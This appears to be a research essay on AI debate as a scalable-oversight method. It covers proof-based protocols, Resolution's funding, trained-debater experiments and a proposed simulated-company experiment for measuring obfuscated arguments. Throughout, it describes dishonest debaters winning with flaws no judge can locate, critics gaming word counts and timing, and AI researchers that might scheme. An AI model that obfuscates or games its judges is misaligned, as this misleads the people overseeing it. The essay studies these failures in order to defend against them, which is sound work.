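### Rules with a proof

The theorists moved from doubly-efficient debate in 2023 to prover-estimator debate in 2025, and then to Li and colleagues' protocol in October 2026. They are relying on rules that reward honesty in theory to also push models toward honesty in training. The history of debate gives some reason for caution, because the 2018 theorem was correct but assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, and people discovered obfuscated arguments only when they held debates.

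The latest protocol is meant to narrow the gap between what can be proved about debate and what can be trained. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator has to keep adapting as the prover learns, whereas the new protocol gives the critic a rule for picking subclaims that works against every opponent. Honesty is then a debater's best strategy whatever the other side does, and on every question rather than only on average. Li and colleagues expect such a game to be much easier to train, but their results are theorems and they did not train any models.

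In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, where Irving was chief scientist, offered to fund work on these problems. Its alignment team ran the £30 million Alignment Project, which also covered fields outside computer science, such as cognitive science. Irving's post with Brown-Cohen also said that academics and non-profits could apply to the Institute for grants of up to £200,000.

In 2026 Irving, Pfau and others from that team founded the non-profit Resolution with researchers from Timaeus, which studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Irving introduced himself as Resolution's chief scientist at a conference in August. He was there to debate scalable oversight with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks current human institutions cannot align a superintelligence.

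The new organisation has far more money than the Alignment Project had. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Debate is one of many areas the grant may cover.

Resolution hopes to prove guarantees for debate under stated assumptions about training, then use experiments to bring real training closer to those assumptions. It does not expect to prove that debate works for neural networks. Its founders say that debate is useless if practical training can't reach the honest outcome, even if that outcome is stable in theory. They hope that research on how networks learn will show which outcomes training can reach. Resolution plans only small and medium-sized experiments, so AI companies will probably still run the largest tests of trained debaters.

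### Training debaters and fixing what breaks

Researchers who train debaters now are counting on serious failures appearing early, in a form they can recognise and fix. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a 2024 talk, argued that debate would need the kind of investment that companies had already made in training models on human feedback. Google DeepMind's 2026 experiments were a step in that direction, with an AI judge instead of people. Brown-Cohen worked on both those experiments and the latest proofs.

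The approach has worked for crude tricks. When Google DeepMind's critic won by writing at great length, the researchers limited how many words it could use. In the smaller project of July 2026, the critic saved its attack for the last turn. The researchers suggested having both sides make their final statements at once, and penalising a critic when the proposer can show that its criticism is spurious. They did not know whether such patches would produce a robust protocol or whether subtler failures would keep appearing.

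Obfuscation is particularly hard to fix this way because an obfuscated argument can look just like a true one in a transcript, while capital letters and invented quotations stand out. Researchers therefore depend on test questions that have known answers and give debaters a chance to obfuscate.

### Why benchmark studies can miss the problem

Few of the usual test questions give them that chance. Researchers generally test scalable oversight by "sandwiching", which means checking whether a non-expert with an AI's help can reach an expert's answer. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a common version in which the debaters have read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge has not read. The debaters may quote from it, and the judge can be sure the quotations are real. In one such study, researchers hired half of New York University's debate team, and judges did significantly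 better with two debaters than with a single consultant.

In this set-up the judge lacks information that both debaters have. If a dishonest debater claims that the butler was at home on the night of the murder, the honest one can find the page on which the butler boards a train. Because both debaters can reread the whole story, an argument about it is unlikely to contain a flaw that neither can find. Elasky and colleagues note that experiments on debate often study judges who lack decisive evidence, so this limitation also applies beyond short stories.

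Comparing debate with a consultant can also hide the problem. Suppose 10% of questions allow an obfuscated argument, and the wrong answer wins on all of them. If judges are right on 80% of the other questions, their overall accuracy is 72%. If they are right 55% of the time with a consultant, a paper could report a clear success for debate.

Many of these studies also assign each debater a side and don't train the debaters. An untrained model defending a wrong answer has no chance to learn which arguments its opponents fail to refute.

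### What Barnes and Irving want instead

In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes asked for experiments with well-informed, well-trained human judges who engage deeply with each debate. She also wanted researchers to ask whether debate reaches the correct answer "with very high reliability" rather than whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. She argued that showing a significant margin takes many trials, so each trial has to be cheap and shallow.

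Rough arithmetic supports her. Suppose debate raises accuracy from 50% to 58%. A study comparing two separate groups needs about 600 judges in each to have an 80% chance of detecting this. At half an hour per judge, that is 600 hours of judging. If judges instead get 29 debates right out of 29, researchers can be 95% confident that their accuracy on questions of that kind is above 90%. The same 600 hours would allow about 20 hours for each of those debates.

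The harm from obfuscation is also easier to detect when judges are accurate. If obfuscation lowers judges' accuracy from 60% to 55%, researchers need about 1,500 debates with obfuscation and 1,500 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If it lowers accuracy from 98% to 93%, they need about 270 of each.

Barnes's standard has weaknesses of its own. If the wrong answer wins on one question in 50, a set of 29 debates has a 56% chance of including no such question. And when judges fall short of the standard, their score alone doesn't show whether they met an obfuscated argument or the honest debater explained things badly.

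Irving shared her view of the standard. He said it distinguished Barnes's original experiments from some of the later ones, a point he had been making to Pfau a few weeks earlier. He emphasized datasets designed to provoke obfuscation. Researchers can use such a dataset to tell whether obfuscation caused a failure, but not to estimate how often it arises in ordinary work, since they chose the questions to make it likely. Deep debates on questions from ordinary work would be better evidence of how often it arises there.

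Irving asked Barnes and Pfau to discuss the design in detail, and Barnes agreed. A large human study appeared in October 2026, but it was nearly the opposite of what Barnes had asked for. Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people online for one session each. In the basic version, each participant read one debate in which each side had three turns of at most 100 words.

The judges fell far short of Barnes's standard even when they felt sure. Judges who had read a debate gave the correct verdict 61% of the time. They gave about a quarter of their verdicts with at least 85% confidence, and 75% of those were correct. The study was about whether debate can correct false beliefs, and its limit of 300 words a side left little room for an argument too large to check.

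Resolution's launch statement and grant announcement mention neither a human debate study nor a dataset on obfuscation.

### When AI systems do the research

AI systems have begun to do alignment research themselves, which makes these choices more urgent. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best of these methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks. The benchmarks showed which methods worked, so nobody had to judge an argument. The paper contrasts these faults with problems that are hard to supervise, such as scalable oversight and eliciting latent knowledge.

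In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes running experiments from conceptual research, which includes working out what to aim for and how to measure it. Debate research needs both. An AI agent could compare ten versions of a debate protocol overnight, but someone also has to decide whether a protocol's assumptions fit real models.

Even the proofs depend on such decisions. A computer check could have exposed the gap in the 2025 proof for prover-estimator debate, but the designers still had to find a definition of stability that closed it. Resolution remarks that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics.

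AI systems will probably present their conceptual research as long arguments in which many steps require judgement. If an argument that a new training method is safe contains a flaw that no model can find, a company may build its next system on a mistake, even if the AI that wrote the argument was honest. Resolution is not confident that automated research will succeed in time even if the AIs involved aren't scheming, because some mistakes are very hard to catch in work that relies on a researcher's taste.

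According to Patel, Christiano says the hope behind current plans is that AI systems will themselves find out how to control superintelligence. People would then have to judge the proposed solution before they had a reliable way to oversee the systems that produced it. Debate was meant to help with this kind of judgement.

Christiano told Patel there was about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence arrives within a year if development does not slow down. On that timescale, AI can speed up proofs and training runs much more than human experiments, because people still need weeks to learn to judge well. Researchers who want evidence from trained human judges therefore have the most to lose by waiting.

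### An experiment that would separate the positions

A decisive experiment needs questions that debaters can answer but can't easily argue about, and a way for researchers to check every step of the argument afterwards. A simulated delivery company could provide both. A program would generate thousands of fictional companies, each with a few dozen depots and several thousand customers. For each company, the debaters would argue about whether closing a particular depot would lower its yearly costs.

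The simulator can work out the answer and check narrower claims, for example that the closure would save at least $30,000 in the northern region. The debaters would have to state every subclaim in a form the simulator can check, but they would not see the results.

Before any debates, the researchers train a model on many solved companies, showing it only whether each closure saved money overall, so it learns to judge whole companies better than their parts. Two copies of this model then debate new companies. Both see the company's records and each other's private notes, and neither can use the simulator. The researchers also keep an unchanged copy to show how the model would have answered each question before it learned to debate. The judge reads the debate and may look up ten deliveries.

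The researchers train four groups of models, one each with a judge alone, ordinary recursive debate, prover-estimator debate and the true answers. In these groups, the model that proposes an answer chooses which one to defend. In a fifth group, the proposing model debates under the ordinary rules but must always defend the wrong answer, which shows whether obfuscation is possible on this task. An AI model trained on the verdicts of practised human judges decides the debates. Word limits, automatic checks on quotations and simultaneous final statements block crude tricks from the start. Training continues long after accuracy has levelled off.

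This need not be expensive. In the July 2026 project, a training step of 512 debates cost about $2.50. At that price, five runs of 1,000 steps for each of the five groups would cost $62,500. Recursive debates are longer and might cost several times as much.

To measure flaws that nobody can find, the researchers examine each debate that a wrong answer wins. They first check whether the unchanged copy had assigned the right answer a probability of at least 90%. If it had, the debaters probably knew the argument was wrong. The simulator then identifies the false subclaims.

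Next, twenty copies of the critic search for the flaw, with ten times as long as the debate allowed. The researchers have trained these copies only to find false subclaims, so training gives them no incentive to hold back. If fewer than three find the flaw, the researchers count it as unlocatable. If an argument ended in 64 subclaims, one of them false, and the copies only guessed, three or more would pick the false one in about one argument out of 280.

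If three or more find the flaw, the debate failed for another reason. The researchers can then show the judge the flaw, and if the verdict doesn't change, the judge is at fault.

The main result is the share of all questions on which a wrong answer wins because the flaw in its argument can't be located, and how that share changes during training. At the end, human judges with several weeks of practice decide 100 debates. If they get at least 96 right, their accuracy is above 90% by the usual statistical standard, which would meet Barnes's demand for reliability.

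| Result | Whose position it supports |
|---|---|
| In ordinary debate, unlocatable flaws win on more than 5% of questions, and the share is still growing | Barnes and Christiano's in 2020 |
| They win on fewer than 1%, although models forced to defend wrong answers often win with them | Those who would train debaters now, since honest answers earn more |
| Even models forced to defend wrong answers rarely produce them | Barnes's in 2025, when she suggested that the recipe for obfuscation may not work for arbitrary claims |
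| Prover-estimator debate removes these wins and still rewards most true answers | The theorists' |
| Prover-estimator debate removes these wins but gives most true answers almost no reward | Barnes's, that the protocol leaves the original problem unsolved |
| Under every set of rules, true answers that the unchanged copy was sure of often lose | Christiano's, that people need another way to learn what models know |

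Several of these results could occur together. Obfuscation is easy in this task because costs add up across regions, so a dishonest debater can spread a false saving thinly over all of them. A low rate of unlocatable flaws would therefore be strong evidence for the optimists. A high rate would show that training can discover obfuscation, but researchers would still have to find out how often debaters have the same opportunity on questions about real code or research.
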